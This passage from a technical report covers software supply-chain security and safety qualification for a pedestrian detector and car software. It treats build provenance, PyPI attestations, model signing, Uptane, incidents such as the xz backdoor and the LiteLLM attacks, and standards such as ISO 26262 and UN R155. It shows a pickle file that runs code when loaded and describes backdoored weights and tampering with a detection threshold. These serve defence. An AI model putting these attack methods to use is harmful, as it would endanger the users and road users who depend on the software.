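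| Source 3 | The system continuously enforces the project's technical rules |
| Source 4 | Two trusted people agree to every change |

The build levels don't assess the code, so a hosted service can correctly compile a backdoor and sign a Build 3 record for it. The source track partly addresses this, because at Source 4 an attacker has to deceive or impersonate a second person.

### Trusted publishing on PyPI

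PyPI uses the same identity tokens to control uploads. A project registers a repository and a workflow file as its trusted publisher. When that workflow runs, PyPI exchanges the workflow's token for an upload credential that expires within 15 minutes, so the project has no permanent token for a poisoned scanner to steal. *PSF Security Engineer Update (PyCon US 2026)* (Larson, 2026) lists six registries with this feature, including npm and Rust's crates.io.

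PyPI advises maintainers to guard a trusted publisher as carefully as a password-like token, because anyone who can change or start the workflow may be able to publish. Trusted publishing also gives users no evidence that a file was unchanged between the build and the download.

Attestations fill that gap. According to PyPI (2024), projects get them automatically if they publish from GitHub through a trusted publisher using the official upload step. The default attestation is much simpler than the trainkit record. It confirms that an authorised publisher uploaded the file, and its certificate identifies the repository and workflow.

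Users can check it with a separate tool. ONNX, the project behind a common file format for neural networks, gives this command for its own Python package, shortened here:

```
pypi-attestations verify pypi \
  --repository <the address of onnx/onnx on GitHub> \
  pypi:onnx-1.20.1-cp313-cp313t-win_amd64.whl
```

The user has to supply the expected repository, which is the fourth step of Northlane's check.

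A missing attestation is hard to interpret. Astral, for example, creates attestations for its programs and container images but doesn't upload them to PyPI, because PyPI's system is incompatible with the identities Astral uses. An attestation that disappears in an update is more suspicious. Python's standard lock file, `pylock.toml`, can record the publisher's identity, and snarky.ca's *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations* recommends that reviewers investigate when an update removes or changes that identity.

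### Rebuilding to check the builder

An attacker who controls the build machine can add code during compilation and still produce a valid record. Other people can detect this if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source, tools and instructions always produce exactly the same file. They build the program on their own machines and compare hashes.

Most builds are not reproducible without some work. Build tools may insert the build time or a folder name, or pack files in whatever order the disk lists them. Two untampered builds of the same source can therefore have different hashes, and nobody can tell whether a harmless timestamp or a backdoor caused the difference without examining the files. Developers solve this by keeping the recorded time, folder names and file order the same in every build.

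Anyone rebuilding a package also needs to know which source to use. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (2026) tried to rebuild packages from a sample of 34,005 files on four registries. An attempt could fail before compilation because the package linked to a missing repository or one without the right code, or because no commit matching the release could be found. An attestation that includes the commit removes this guesswork.

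Neural networks are harder to reproduce. Graphics chips add numbers in varying order, and since each addition rounds slightly, two training runs with the same data can end with different weights. Northlane can force a fixed order, which usually slows training, but a customer would still need the private photographs and the same hardware to repeat walkernet's training. A signed record made during training is therefore usually the only practical evidence of a model's origin.

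### Model files that can run code

For years, the usual way to save a PyTorch model was with pickle, Python's built-in method for storing objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and one possible instruction is to call a function. The following program stores an object and loads it again:

```python
import os, pickle

class Weights:
    def __reduce__(self):
        return (os.system, ("echo this ran during loading",))

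stored = pickle.dumps(Weights())
pickle.loads(stored)          # prints the message
```

The message is harmless, but the command could just as easily have copied the machine's credentials. An engineer who downloads a pickled model and loads it to try it on one picture runs the publisher's code before the network processes the picture.

Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, PyTorch by default loads such files in a restricted mode that accepts only a short list of functions. The same release fixed a flaw in that mode that had allowed a specially made file to run code.

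Safetensors, a format from Hugging Face, removes the instructions altogether. A file holds a header and then the numbers:

```
8 bytes   length of the header
header    {"layer1.weight": {"dtype": "F32",
           "shape": [64, 3, 7, 7], "data_offsets": [0, 37632]}}
rest      the weights
```

The header in this example describes 64 × 3 × 7 × 7 = 9,408 numbers of 4 bytes each, or 37,632 bytes in total. The loader copies them into memory without running any code from the file. A hostile file could still exploit a bug in the loader, though that is much harder than adding one line to a pickle.

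However, weights need code that defines the network's layers, and some models on Hugging Face come with their own Python files for this. If a developer sets `trust_remote_code`, the Transformers library downloads and runs those files, so the safe format of the weights no longer protects the machine. A weights-only format also doesn't protect against the backdoor in streetbase, because that backdoor is in the weights themselves.

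### Signing a model

The OpenSSF Model Signing specification, from the Linux Foundation's group for open-source security, applies Sigstore's approach to models. A publisher hashes every file in the model's folder, lists the hashes and signs the list. The customer recomputes the hashes and verifies the signature. According to *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026), a publisher can sign with a plain key, a company's certificates or Sigstore's short-lived keys.

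The signature should cover the whole folder. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that changes templates and settings while leaving the signed weights alone. The attack fails if the publisher signs the complete bundle and the customer checks it when the model runs, but the paper finds that this is rare on open model hubs. In walkernet, an attacker could change a settings file that holds the score above which the car treats a detection as a person. If the attacker raised that score from 0.50 to 0.95, the car would ignore most pedestrians even though the weights still passed their check.

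Converting a model also invalidates its signature, since the new file has a different hash. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) argues that hashing and signing again after every change is too slow for very large models, but hashing is fast for a small detector like walkernet. Walkernet's 25 million 32-bit parameters take up 100 megabytes, which a computer hashing 500 megabytes a second can process in a fifth of a second. A carmaker that converts walkernet to 8 bits should verify Northlane's signature first, then sign the converted file together with a record of the original's hash.

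Nvidia signs the models in its public catalogue, but *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that customers have to check the signatures by hand when they download them. A customer who skips the check gets no benefit from the signature.

### How a vehicle checks an update

A car has to check updates without an engineer present, and it may spend weeks in a garage. It also contains many small computers from different suppliers, some too weak to verify long chains of signatures. Uptane, an open standard for vehicle updates, deals with these conditions by dividing authority between two servers.

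The image repository lists every piece of software the carmaker has approved, with its hash, and the carmaker keeps the most important signing keys offline. The director selects the software each car should install. It must respond to individual cars at any hour, so its keys are online and easier to steal.

When the director offers a car lightwatch 2.1.0, the car's main computer carries out these checks before installing it:

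1. The signatures on both servers' lists are valid.
2. Neither list has expired, so an attacker can't hold the car on old software indefinitely by replaying an old list.
3. The version is no older than the installed one. Otherwise an attacker could send back lightwatch 2.0.0, which has a genuine signature and perhaps a known flaw.
4. Both lists give the same hash for the file, and the downloaded file matches it.
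5. The software is meant for the computer that will receive it.

An attacker who steals only the director's keys can choose among approved files but can't add a new one. A less powerful computer in the car may check only the director's list, so it has less protection if the attacker also gets into the car's internal network.

Checking a signature at installation does not detect later tampering. Many vehicle computers therefore also use secure boot, in which the chip verifies the software's signature at each start and blocks altered code from running. Models and maps need the same check if the car loads them as separate files.

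None of these checks would stop an attacker who added code to lightwatch before the carmaker signed it. Every car would verify the update and install it. The carmaker has to catch the malicious code before signing, and it can limit the harm by sending each update to a small group of cars first.

### Five hard cases

The table applies the checks to four attacks and one flaw that researchers found before any known attack.

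| Case | File unchanged since upload | Valid signature or publisher identity | Expected source |
|---|---|---|---|
| xz, 2024 | Pass | Pass | Fail: the release contained a script missing from the repository |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Pass | Nothing to check | Fail: no matching source |
| Red Hat packages on npm, June 2026 | Pass | Pass | Fail, but only if the check covers the branch |
| npm trusted publishing flaw, October 2026 | Pass | Pass | Fail, but only if the check covers the repository's permanent number |
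| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Pass | Pass | Fail: the code came from a lookalike repository |

The attacker in the xz case was a maintainer of the compression tool. Using the name Jia Tan, they contributed for more than two years, gained the right to publish releases, and signed two backdoored versions in February and March 2024. On some Linux systems, the backdoor could have let the attacker run commands through the remote login service. Most of the harmful code was hidden in the repository in files that looked like test data, but the script that activated it was only in the release archives, from which Linux distributions build their packages.

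Rebuilding a distribution's package from that archive would have reproduced the backdoor exactly. Comparing the archive with the repository would have revealed the extra script, but release archives often contain generated files that the repository lacks, so few people would have found a difference alarming. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor because remote logins were taking half a second longer than usual. If Jia Tan had also put the script in the repository, even a perfect build record would not have exposed it, and only a careful reading of the code could have.

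The malware published with a stolen token in the March LiteLLM attack had no build record. Users had no reason to expect one, because LiteLLM had not yet adopted trusted publishing, which PyPI uses to identify the signers of attestations. Mozilla.ai's *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* suggests downloading a package and comparing it with the tagged source. That comparison would have exposed the malware, but the article says such measures don't scale to hundreds of dependencies.

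In June 2026 attackers published a credential-stealing worm in more than 30 of Red Hat's npm packages, and every automatic control accepted it. Proulx (2026), in *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch*, explains that npm checked the name of the workflow file but accepted that file from any branch of the repository. The attackers used a throwaway branch and left the protected main branch untouched. The build record listed the throwaway branch, but nobody compared it with the branch Red Hat normally released from. Astral allows releases only from its main branch, which would have blocked this route. In September npm added another safeguard. A person can now approve a staged release only after a malware scan has finished, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026).

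Zorz (2026) explains in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* that npm recorded a trusted publisher by its repository's name and ignored the permanent number that GitHub also assigns. If a maintainer renamed or deleted the repository, a stranger could register the old name, add a workflow with the right filename and publish the package. Researchers at Bloom Security demonstrated the takeover on their own package and counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, with over a million combined monthly downloads.

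The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) reports that the flaw affected only repositories that had never published the package, because the first successful release tied the package to the permanent number. This also makes an attack harder to notice, since users would have no earlier record from that repository to compare. If previous releases had no attestation, a malicious release with one would look like an improvement.

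Bloom reported the flaw on 6 June, and GitHub announced the fix on 2 October. Nobody knows whether attackers used the flaw. A new trusted publisher on npm now expires after 48 hours unless it publishes something. PyPI's documentation describes a similar weakness for projects on GitLab. A stranger who re-creates a deleted account name there can pass as the old publisher.

In LiteLLM's October attack, the genuine pipeline fetched its code from the lookalike account Berri-AI. A publisher check would have passed because the pipeline was the right one. Comparing the fetched source with the expected one would have caught the substitution, provided that the build record included the fetched source. A program comparing the two names would notice the extra hyphen, which a person could easily overlook.

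On 15 November LiteLLM switched its releases to Sigstore-style signing, which leaves no stored key for a thief to steal. This would not have stopped the October release, because the hijacked pipeline could have obtained a valid certificate. The Hacker News reports that the attacker deleted the records of the release runs about 13 minutes after publication. An entry in Sigstore's public log would have survived and could have helped investigators.

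Martin-Jones writes in *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support* that trusted publishing and attestations let responders trace the malicious activity in the Ultralytics attack.

### How many packages have evidence, and who checks it

PyPI (2025) reported that by the end of 2025, more than 50,000 of its projects used trusted publishing and 17% of that year's uploads had an attestation. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* counted packages instead of uploads and found adoption between 2.0% and 6.6% across crates.io, npm, PyPI and RubyGems in 2026. The results are compatible because a few frequently updated projects account for many uploads, while most packages rarely change.

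These figures count the packages that offer evidence. Probably far fewer users check it, since verification usually requires an extra tool and a list of expected repositories.

Northlane therefore can't refuse every package that lacks an attestation. If it uses 150 Python packages and 17% of them have one, that rule would block about 125. A more workable rule is to record each package's publisher when the engineers first approve it, and to stop the build if the publisher changes or the package's attestation disappears. PyPI describes the same approach. This rule would not have caught either LiteLLM attack, but it would have caught the last two malicious Ultralytics releases, which the attackers uploaded with a stolen token after the project had begun publishing attestations.

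## Qualifying third-party software for safety use

Northlane can know which file it has, who built it and from what source, and still not know whether the software is suitable for use in a car. Safety engineers faced this problem long before SBOMs existed, because they have used other people's operating systems and libraries for decades. They address it through qualification, which means gathering evidence that an existing component suits a stated safety use. That evidence covers one version in one setting, so a security update can invalidate part of it.

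### Software of unknown provenance

IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, first appeared in 2006 and calls such software SOUP, or software of unknown provenance. AAMI's *Medical device software—Software life cycle processes* (2016), the American edition, applies the term to generally available software that was not developed for a medical device, and to older software without adequate records of its development.

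"Provenance" in "software of unknown provenance" (SOUP) therefore means something different from provenance in a signed build record. A Python package with a flawless build record is still SOUP, because the record shows where the file came from, not how its developers specified and tested it.

Suppose an infusion pump keeps the maximum dose of each drug in recordbox, an invented open-source database. The Johner Institute, a German consultancy for medical device makers, recommends documenting each SOUP item in a table. The pump's entry might be:

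| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name and version | recordbox 3.4.1 |
| Manufacturer | The recordbox project |
| What the pump needs from it | After a power cut during a write, it returns the old dose limit or the new one, never a mixture |
| What it needs from the pump | 2 megabytes of memory and a supported operating system |
| Where to find its faults | The project's public bug list and release notes |

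The manufacturer then tests the third row on the real pump, for example by cutting the power several thousand times. It doesn't have to specify the rest of the database. The Johner Institute notes that some manufacturers try to specify a complete component, which is unlikely to work for something like an operating system.

The manufacturer must also review the faults that recordbox's developers have published. Most will not affect the pump, but one might describe lost writes on the type of memory card it uses. CodeSecure, which sells code-analysis tools, also quotes a rule that manufacturers must consider "failure or unexpected results from SOUP" as a possible cause of a hazardous situation. So the pump's designers assume that the database will someday return a wrong limit and add a fixed ceiling in the motor controller.

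How much qualification work a manufacturer must do depends on the software's safety class. The highest is Class C, where a failure could cause death or serious injury (*First experiences with the implementation of the European standard EN 62304*, an account of a radiotherapy unit).

American rules can be stricter about the component's developers. Since August 2023, according to the Johner Institute, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has assigned each device a Basic or Enhanced documentation level, which applies to the device's off-the-shelf software. At the Enhanced level, the manufacturer must also show that the component's developers used sound methods and will maintain it. Few volunteer projects can supply that evidence, but the FDA lets manufacturers justify the component through risk controls such as the pump's fixed ceiling.

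Buying SOUP advertised as "certified" does not reduce the work of qualifying it. IEC 62304 is a process standard, so a certificate can at most cover how the supplier works. The Johner Institute calls such advertising misleading.

The SOUP rules are hard to apply to AI models. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* points out that many open-source language models would count as SOUP. A manufacturer can specify what it needs from a database in a few lines, but doing so for a model that answers free-text questions is much harder. A draft of the standard's second edition from BSI, the British standards body, keeps the SOUP rules and recognises that training data has its own life cycle. However, it leaves data quality and the validation of an AI system's emergent behaviour out of scope. The Johner Institute reported in July 2026 that the new edition might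 not be published until 2029.

### Components and tools in cars

ISO 26262 has separate rules for software that ships in the car and for the tools used to make it. Both are in *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*, a 2018 document that ISO has marked for revision. How strict the rules are depends on the automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL, which runs from A to D. Engineers set the level by asking how badly a failure could hurt someone, how often the car is in a situation where that could happen, and whether the driver could still prevent the harm.

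To qualify a shipped component, engineers specify what it must do, in which configuration and up to which ASIL. They then verify that it meets those requirements in normal operation and when something goes wrong. This works well for a small mathematics library with a clear specification.

Part 8 also allows an argument from experience, called "proven in use". For ASIL D, engineers need 70% confidence that the component causes fewer than one observable incident in a billion hours. If incidents happen at random at a rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−λ*T*). That chance has to fall to 30%, so:

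*T* = ln(1 / 0.3) / λ = 1.2 / 10⁻⁹ = 1.2 billion hours

A proven-in-use argument can require more than a billion hours of operation without an incident. A million cars that each drive for an hour a day would need more than three years to collect them. Engineers must analyse any later modification before they can count those hours towards a new version. For open-source libraries the argument usually fails earlier, because nobody records the hours or the incidents.

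Tools get a confidence level instead, which depends on two judgements:

| Could a fault in the tool put an error in the car, or hide one? | Would another step prevent or catch it? | Tool confidence level |
|---|---|---|
| No | Irrelevant | 1 |
| Yes | Very likely | 1 |
| Yes | Perhaps | 2 |
| Yes | Unlikely or unknown | 3 |

A tool at confidence level 1 needs no qualification. Engineers can qualify a tool at level 2 or 3 by pointing to its earlier use, assessing how its makers developed it, or testing it directly. Mull, the program that comma.ai used to check its safety tests, would meet the first condition for a level above 1, because a fault in it could have hidden an error.

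### Sorting existing software

Many components are too large or too poorly documented for the ordinary qualification route. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Use of pre-existing software architectural elements* (2024), better known as ISO/PAS 8926, gives carmakers a way to deal with software whose developers did not follow ISO 26262. Engineers grade it twice. The P grade reflects uncertainty about how people developed it:

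- P1: there is evidence that the developers followed a suitable national or international standard, or another functional safety standard.
- P2: there are gaps in that evidence, but engineers judge them acceptable or can mitigate them.
- P3: everything else.

The C grade reflects complexity, which engineers can measure by, say, counting lines of code or possible paths through it. Software gets C1 if no measure indicates high complexity, C2 if the complexity is high but acceptable or manageable, and C3 otherwise. The two grades give a class:

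| | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Class I | Class I | Class II |
| C2 | Class II | Class II | Class II |
| C3 | Class II | Class II | Not recommended |

Class I software goes through the ordinary qualification in ISO 26262. Class II needs a plan of extra safety activities, which can include working out the component's internal design from its code. The table has exceptions. For instance, engineers may choose Class I for a P1, C2 component if its development evidence suggests the risk from complexity is low enough.

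Suppose Northlane wants to run walkernet on quickinfer, an invented open-source inference runtime. Its developers review each other's changes and run automatic tests, but they have no written requirements and follow no standard, so quickinfer can't be rated P1. Northlane's engineers could write requirements for the 40 mathematical operations that walkernet uses, test those operations thoroughly and argue for P2. They could also build quickinfer without its other 300 operations, which would support C2. P2 and C2 together would make it Class II. If the engineers do neither, quickinfer may get P3 and C3, and ISO advises against using software with those ratings.

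Leaving unused operations out of the runtime is worthwhile because ISO asks engineers to show that unused functions can't interfere with safety, and removing them is the easiest way to do that. A smaller runtime also has fewer flaws to patch later.

The grades estimate the likelihood of accidental faults, so a good grade does not protect against an attacker. A maintainer like Jia Tan, who planted the xz backdoor, could follow a standard scrupulously. A signed build record would not move quickinfer from P3 to P2, because it contains no evidence about requirements or tests.

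### What changes for machine learning

Ordinary qualification starts from a specification, but nobody can fully specify what a pedestrian looks like. *A review on AI Safety in highly automated driving* describes an analysis by Salay and colleagues, who concluded that machine-learning systems could satisfy a large part of ISO 26262 but that some issues remain open. One is that such a system can create hazards through its complex interaction with people, even when it doesn't malfunction.

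ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, fills part of this gap for AI in road vehicles. It covers "output insufficiencies", where the software runs as its programmers intended but the network still gives a wrong answer. For example, walkernet could miss people in wheelchairs because few appeared in its training images, even if every line of code is correct. Engineers therefore set safety requirements for the datasets as well as the network, analyse which inputs could make the network fail, and monitor it after release. The document also has a clause on confidence in AI development frameworks and tools.

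UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, applies to vehicles that drive without human supervision, so a driver-assistance system like openpilot is outside its scope. The maker has to write a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe, with evidence for each step. The standard covers machine learning, tools, off-the-shelf components and legacy software, but it sets no minimum accuracy for a detector. The maker has to argue, for example, that its training data represents the roads where the vehicle will drive, and an assessor can challenge that argument.

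Neither document is enough to qualify an open model. Under both, a carmaker that uses a downloaded backbone such as streetbase has to explain why it is acceptable not to know which images the backbone was trained on. The most convincing evidence will probably come from the carmaker's own tests of the finished detector.

### A training framework that never ships

Under ISO 26262, the training framework is a tool, although it influences the car's behaviour more than most shipped components do. Medical device makers distinguish tools from shipped components in a similar way. The Johner Institute classes compilers and linkers as process software rather than SOUP, and the FDA expects manufacturers to validate such tools.

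Suppose trainkit 2.6.0 has a bug that silently drops training images in which a person touches the edge of the picture. Walkernet's overall accuracy falls by a tenth of a percentage point, so nobody investigates. But the detector is now worse at spotting people just stepping into view, when detecting them matters most.

The bug can put an error in the car, and Northlane's tests determine whether a later step would catch it. If Northlane measures only one accuracy figure for all images, detection is unlikely and trainkit is at level 3. If it also measures accuracy separately for people at the edge, children, wheelchair users and night scenes, it can argue for a lower level. For a framework with millions of lines of code, improving the tests of the finished network is usually more useful than trying to qualify the framework itself, and better tests would also catch faults in the data.

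Overall accuracy isn't enough, because accuracy for a single class of object can vary much more between identical training runs. In *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems*, Pham, Qian and colleagues (2020) trained six kinds of network on three datasets, repeating identical runs many times, and isolated the variation that came only from the software libraries, such as from the order in which parallel calculations finished. Overall accuracy differed by up to 2.9% between runs, and accuracy for a single class by up to 52.4%.

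Those differences arose without any change of version. If Northlane updates trainkit and retrains walkernet once, it can't tell whether a change in accuracy comes from the new version or from chance. It needs several runs with each version. It also has to test the weights that will ship, because good results for one run's weights are weak evidence about the next run's.

### Linux in a safety role

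Linux is much harder to qualify than quickinfer. It has about 40 million lines of source code, and its contributors did not write it to ISO 26262. Autoware runs on Linux, so one kernel fault could stop the detector, the planner and the controller together. The kernel can also end a running program to free memory when the computer runs out, and that program might be the pedestrian detector.

ELISA (Enabling Linux in Safety Applications) is a Linux Foundation project that works on this problem. Ahmann (2026), in *ELISA Project Overview*, describes its mission as maintaining elements, processes and tools that companies can use in Linux-based systems "amenable to safety certification". He also says the project can't engineer a company's system to be safe or relieve the company of legal responsibility. According to the ELISA Project, he stressed at a meeting in August 2026 that the project does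 not aim to deliver a safety-certified version of Linux.

The ELISA Project reports that one of its working groups examines how Linux could fail in a safety-critical system, looking at memory isolation, how the kernel allocates memory, and the boundaries between programs. The project also announced that it would join a conference track in October 2026 on tracing requirements to kernel code and tests. This work could help a carmaker applying ISO/PAS 8926 argue that the gaps in Linux's development process are acceptable or that Linux's complexity is manageable, but the carmaker would still have to make the argument for its own configuration.

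Responsibility is also hard to assign. ISO 26262 expects a carmaker and its supplier to sign a development interface agreement (DIA) that states who does what, but nobody can sign one on behalf of the thousands of people who write Linux. *Discussion papers related to the Linux Foundation ELISA project* describes Lukas Bulwahn's proposal for a "Pseudo-DIA", which frames the relationship with the kernel community in those terms. Such a document can describe how the community works, but it can't oblige anyone to fix a fault by a set date.

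A commercial supplier can accept that obligation. Red Hat, which sells Linux to businesses, set out to build an in-vehicle version that cars can update on the road and that stays "continuously certified" as it changes. The company called this a huge task.

Designers can also make safety depend less on Linux. If a small separate controller enforces the limits on steering and braking, as the panda board does for openpilot, a kernel crash is less dangerous and Linux can be qualified with weaker evidence. The car still needs a second path that doesn't rely on Linux, such as a radar that can brake the car by itself, in case the detector misses a pedestrian.

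### A security fix for a qualified runtime

Suppose Northlane has finished its safety evidence for walkernet on quickinfer 3.2.0. A month later, quickinfer's developers announce that a specially made model file can overwrite memory when the runtime loads it. They fixed the flaw in version 3.4.0, which also contains 900 other changes.

Security advice, such as that from Haque and colleagues, is to upgrade vulnerable dependencies to patched versions. But ISO/PAS 8926 applies to a specific version and configuration, so the upgrade replaces the component that Northlane's evidence describes. The dispute over fast and slow updates is sharper here because both choices can hurt people. AAMI's edition of IEC 62304 treats maintenance as equally important to development because many medical device incidents are related to service or maintenance, including inappropriate software updates.

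#### How a new version changes the answers

Rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions, as two lines of Python show:

```python
(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3    # 0.6000000000000001
0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)    # 0.6
```

A network adds millions of numbers for each image, and a new runtime may add them in a different order to run faster on the newest chips. It may also merge two operations into one or store intermediate results at lower precision.

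PyTorch provides a measured example. Versions 1.7 to 1.11 multiplied matrices in a fast, less precise format called TF32 by default on Nvidia chips that support it. Version 1.12 turned this off. PyTorch's guide *CUDA semantics* gives the errors for a product of two matrices with 10,240 rows and columns each, whose entries have an average size of about 81:

| | TF32 on | TF32 off |
|---|---|---|
| Largest error | 0.1747 | 0.0031 |
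| Largest error relative to the average entry | 0.22% | 0.0039% |

A team that upgraded from 1.11 to 1.12 without changing its own code could therefore get different numbers. The largest error is 56 times smaller in 1.12, but the change can still move a pedestrian's score across a detection threshold that engineers chose using the old arithmetic.

Northlane can measure this by running both versions of quickinfer on the same recorded images and counting the decisions that differ. If none differ in *n* independent images, the true rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. For 30,000 images that is 1 in 10,000. A camera that delivers 10 images a second produces 36,000 an hour, so there could still be up to 3.6 changed decisions an hour. Most would be harmless, since a tracker combines many images of the same person, but engineers should also check how far the scores moved. If no score moved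 by more than 0.0001, only detections within 0.0001 of the threshold could flip.

#### Which evidence to repeat

Northlane can install version 3.4.0, or it can copy only the repair into 3.2.0, which is called backporting. A reasonable plan for each would be:

| Evidence | Update to 3.4.0 | Backport to 3.2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Hash, SBOM entry and build record | Replace | Replace |
| Review of published faults | Repeat for the new version | Record the repaired flaw and check for others |
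| P and C grades | Reassess | Confirm |
| Tests of the 40 operations | Repeat all | Repeat all, since they run automatically |
| Comparison of walkernet's outputs | Repeat | Repeat, unless the arithmetic code is identical |
| Accuracy for each group of pedestrians | Repeat if any output changed | Keep if no output changed |
| Speed and memory use on the car's computer | Repeat | Repeat |
| Tests with the planner and controller | Repeat | Repeat a selection |
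| Track and road tests | Repeat if decisions or timing changed | Usually keep |
| Confidence in the compiler | Reassess if 3.4.0 needs a newer one | Keep |
| Safety case | Revise and approve | Revise and approve |

AAMI's edition defines regression testing as the testing needed to determine that a change has not harmed function, reliability or performance or introduced new defects. By that definition, the speed test belongs in both columns, because a repair that adds a check to a loop can slow the runtime. In a car, a detector that responds 50 milliseconds late has the same effect as braking 50 milliseconds late.

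#### How to limit the work

An impact analysis comes first because it determines how much of the table applies and how urgent the repair is. ISO's list for a component includes its ASIL, interfaces, timing and configuration data, and the hardware and software around it. The interface matters most here because the car loads a single model file and checks its signature first, so an attacker would need to get a hostile file signed to exploit the flaw. Northlane can reasonably put the repair in its next scheduled release. If the flaw were in the code that resizes camera images, data from outside the car would reach it constantly, and the repair might have to go out within days.

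Engineers can also reduce the work of later repairs by isolating the runtime. Suppose quickinfer runs as a separate program that can read camera images and write a list of pedestrians, with no network access and a fixed share of memory. A change to quickinfer can then alter or delay the list, but it can't corrupt the planner's memory. Northlane can keep its existing evidence for the planner and concentrate on whether the list is right and arrives on time. It also needs good evidence that the isolation works, and if Linux provides the isolation, that evidence has to address the open questions about Linux.

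Backporting reduces the change from 900 items to a few lines. If Northlane keeps quickinfer's file loader and arithmetic in separate libraries, and its builds are reproducible, repairing the loader does not change the arithmetic library's hash. The unchanged library gives the same results on the same hardware and driver, so the old accuracy figures still apply.

The drawbacks of a private copy appear over time. Because the version number is still 3.2.0, scanners will keep reporting the flaw until Northlane labels its copy clearly and issues a VEX statement. Nobody outside the company tests that copy. As the public code changes, each further repair becomes harder to transfer, and after two years an engineer may be rewriting repairs instead of copying them. Ahmann lists a separate safety version of the Linux kernel among the things that ELISA cannot create, and cites the "continuous process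 improvement argument". Much of the case for trusting Linux rests on the steady review and repair that the public kernel gets, which a private copy would lose.

Backports are a good way to fix flaws until the next major release, but a poor substitute for it. A carmaker that plans to sell a model for seven years should budget for several complete requalifications. It's better to automate most of the tests before an urgent flaw appears.

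If no repair is ready, the Johner Institute's list of responses to a SOUP problem offers other options: replacing the component, switching off a function, telling users how to handle the fault or forbidding further use of the device. Northlane could have a carmaker block new model files until the repaired runtime arrives, which removes the danger without changing any qualified code.

### Recording safety evidence in SPDX

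To use the table, Northlane's engineers must find every requirement, test and report that depends on quickinfer. Companies tend to keep these in different places. Calendify's *SBOMS and supply chains*, a listing of conference talks, describes the material as scattered across proprietary systems, spreadsheets and PDFs. In *What is new in SPDX 3.1*, a 2026 talk from the same conference, the speaker said that people handling a security fix in a safety-critical product today use spreadsheets at best.

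The SPDX project wants to put safety evidence in the same file format as the SBOM. *The SPDX Safety Profile Release Candidate* (Pappler, 2025) presents safety fields planned for version 3.1. The ELISA Project's *SPDX Safety Profile* (2025) shows how the profile would link requirements, design, code and tests with the qualification of components and tools. SPDX (2026) lists the standards the profile should support, including ISO 26262 and IEC 62304.

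For quickinfer, a much simplified set of links could be:

```
walkernet 3
└── dependsOn          quickinfer 3.2.0
    ├── hasSpecification   R12: answer within 40 milliseconds
    │   └── hasTestCase        T31: 10,000 images on the car's computer
    │       └── hasEvidence        report of 3 November 2026
    └── hasSpecification   R13: scores within 0.001 of the reference
        └── hasTestCase        T32: 30,000 recorded images
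            └── hasEvidence        report of 5 November 2026
```

When the repair arrives, a program can follow the links from quickinfer and list both tests and both reports for an engineer to review. FOSDEM's *Application of the SPDX Safety Profile in the Safety Scope* lists this kind of impact analysis after a security update as one purpose of the profile. According to the paper, tracing usually works well within one vendor's tools but breaks down between tools from different vendors, where people match items by name or maintain lists by hand.

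Like a list of dependencies, the links can be incomplete. If nobody linked the night-time accuracy test to quickinfer, the program will leave that test out, and the engineers may ship the new runtime without repeating it. Northlane can look for missing links by deliberately breaking the runtime in a test build, for example by adding a small error to every score. Any test that fails but isn't linked to quickinfer needs a link.

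## What vehicle cybersecurity rules require

Suppose that researchers publish the flaw in pixjpeg, the picture decoder hidden inside Northlane's lightwatch. A law could place three separate duties on a carmaker that uses lightwatch. Under a duty to manage risk, the carmaker must look for such flaws and repair the ones that matter. Under a duty to hold a record, it must be able to show which cars contain which software. Under a duty to disclose, it must hand that record to somebody else. The main rules combine these duties differently:

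| Rule | Risk to manage | Record to hold | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Cyberattacks, including those that come through suppliers | Risk assessments, tests and protective measures | To the approval authority |
| UN Regulation 156 | Updates that change an approved function | Software versions, hashes and update history | To the approval authority |
| US connected-vehicle rule | Software and hardware linked to China or Russia | Origin of proprietary software | A declaration before sale, and the evidence on request |

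### Supplier risks under UN Regulation 155

In many countries a carmaker can't sell a new model until an authority certifies that it meets the regulations, a step called type approval. Regulation 155 (R155), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), made cybersecurity part of type approval. According to Resillion's *What is UN 155?*, the regulation has applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2023) counts 58 parties to the UN agreement that applied R155 in June 2023. The United States and China were not among them.

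The carmaker first needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, which is valid for up to three years. It then needs approval for each vehicle type. The text, UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), has three main passages on suppliers:

- The carmaker must show how it will manage "dependencies that may exist with contracted suppliers".
- It must "identify and manage, for the vehicle type being approved, supplier-related risks".
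- The authority must check that the carmaker has collected and verified the required information "through the supply chain".

The "dependencies" in the first passage are business relationships, not software packages. Open-source volunteers usually have no contract with the carmaker or its suppliers, so that passage does not cover framekit or pixjpeg. The carmaker still has to consider them, because it must do an "exhaustive risk assessment" that covers a list of threats in an annex. Three of those threats match attacks or flaws in the supply chain:

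| Threat in the annex | Example | Remedy in the annex |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody manipulates the software before an intact update process begins | The October LiteLLM release, which a genuine pipeline built from a false source | Secure update procedures |
| Software "engineered to enable an attack" | The xz backdoor | Best practices in development |
| Software bugs, especially if nobody tested for known ones | The pixjpeg flaw | Best practices, and security tests with adequate coverage |

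The first remedy is a poor match for its threat, since a secure update procedure would still deliver software that an attacker altered before the carmaker signed it. R155 requires the carmaker to find another suitable remedy when the listed one is not sufficient.

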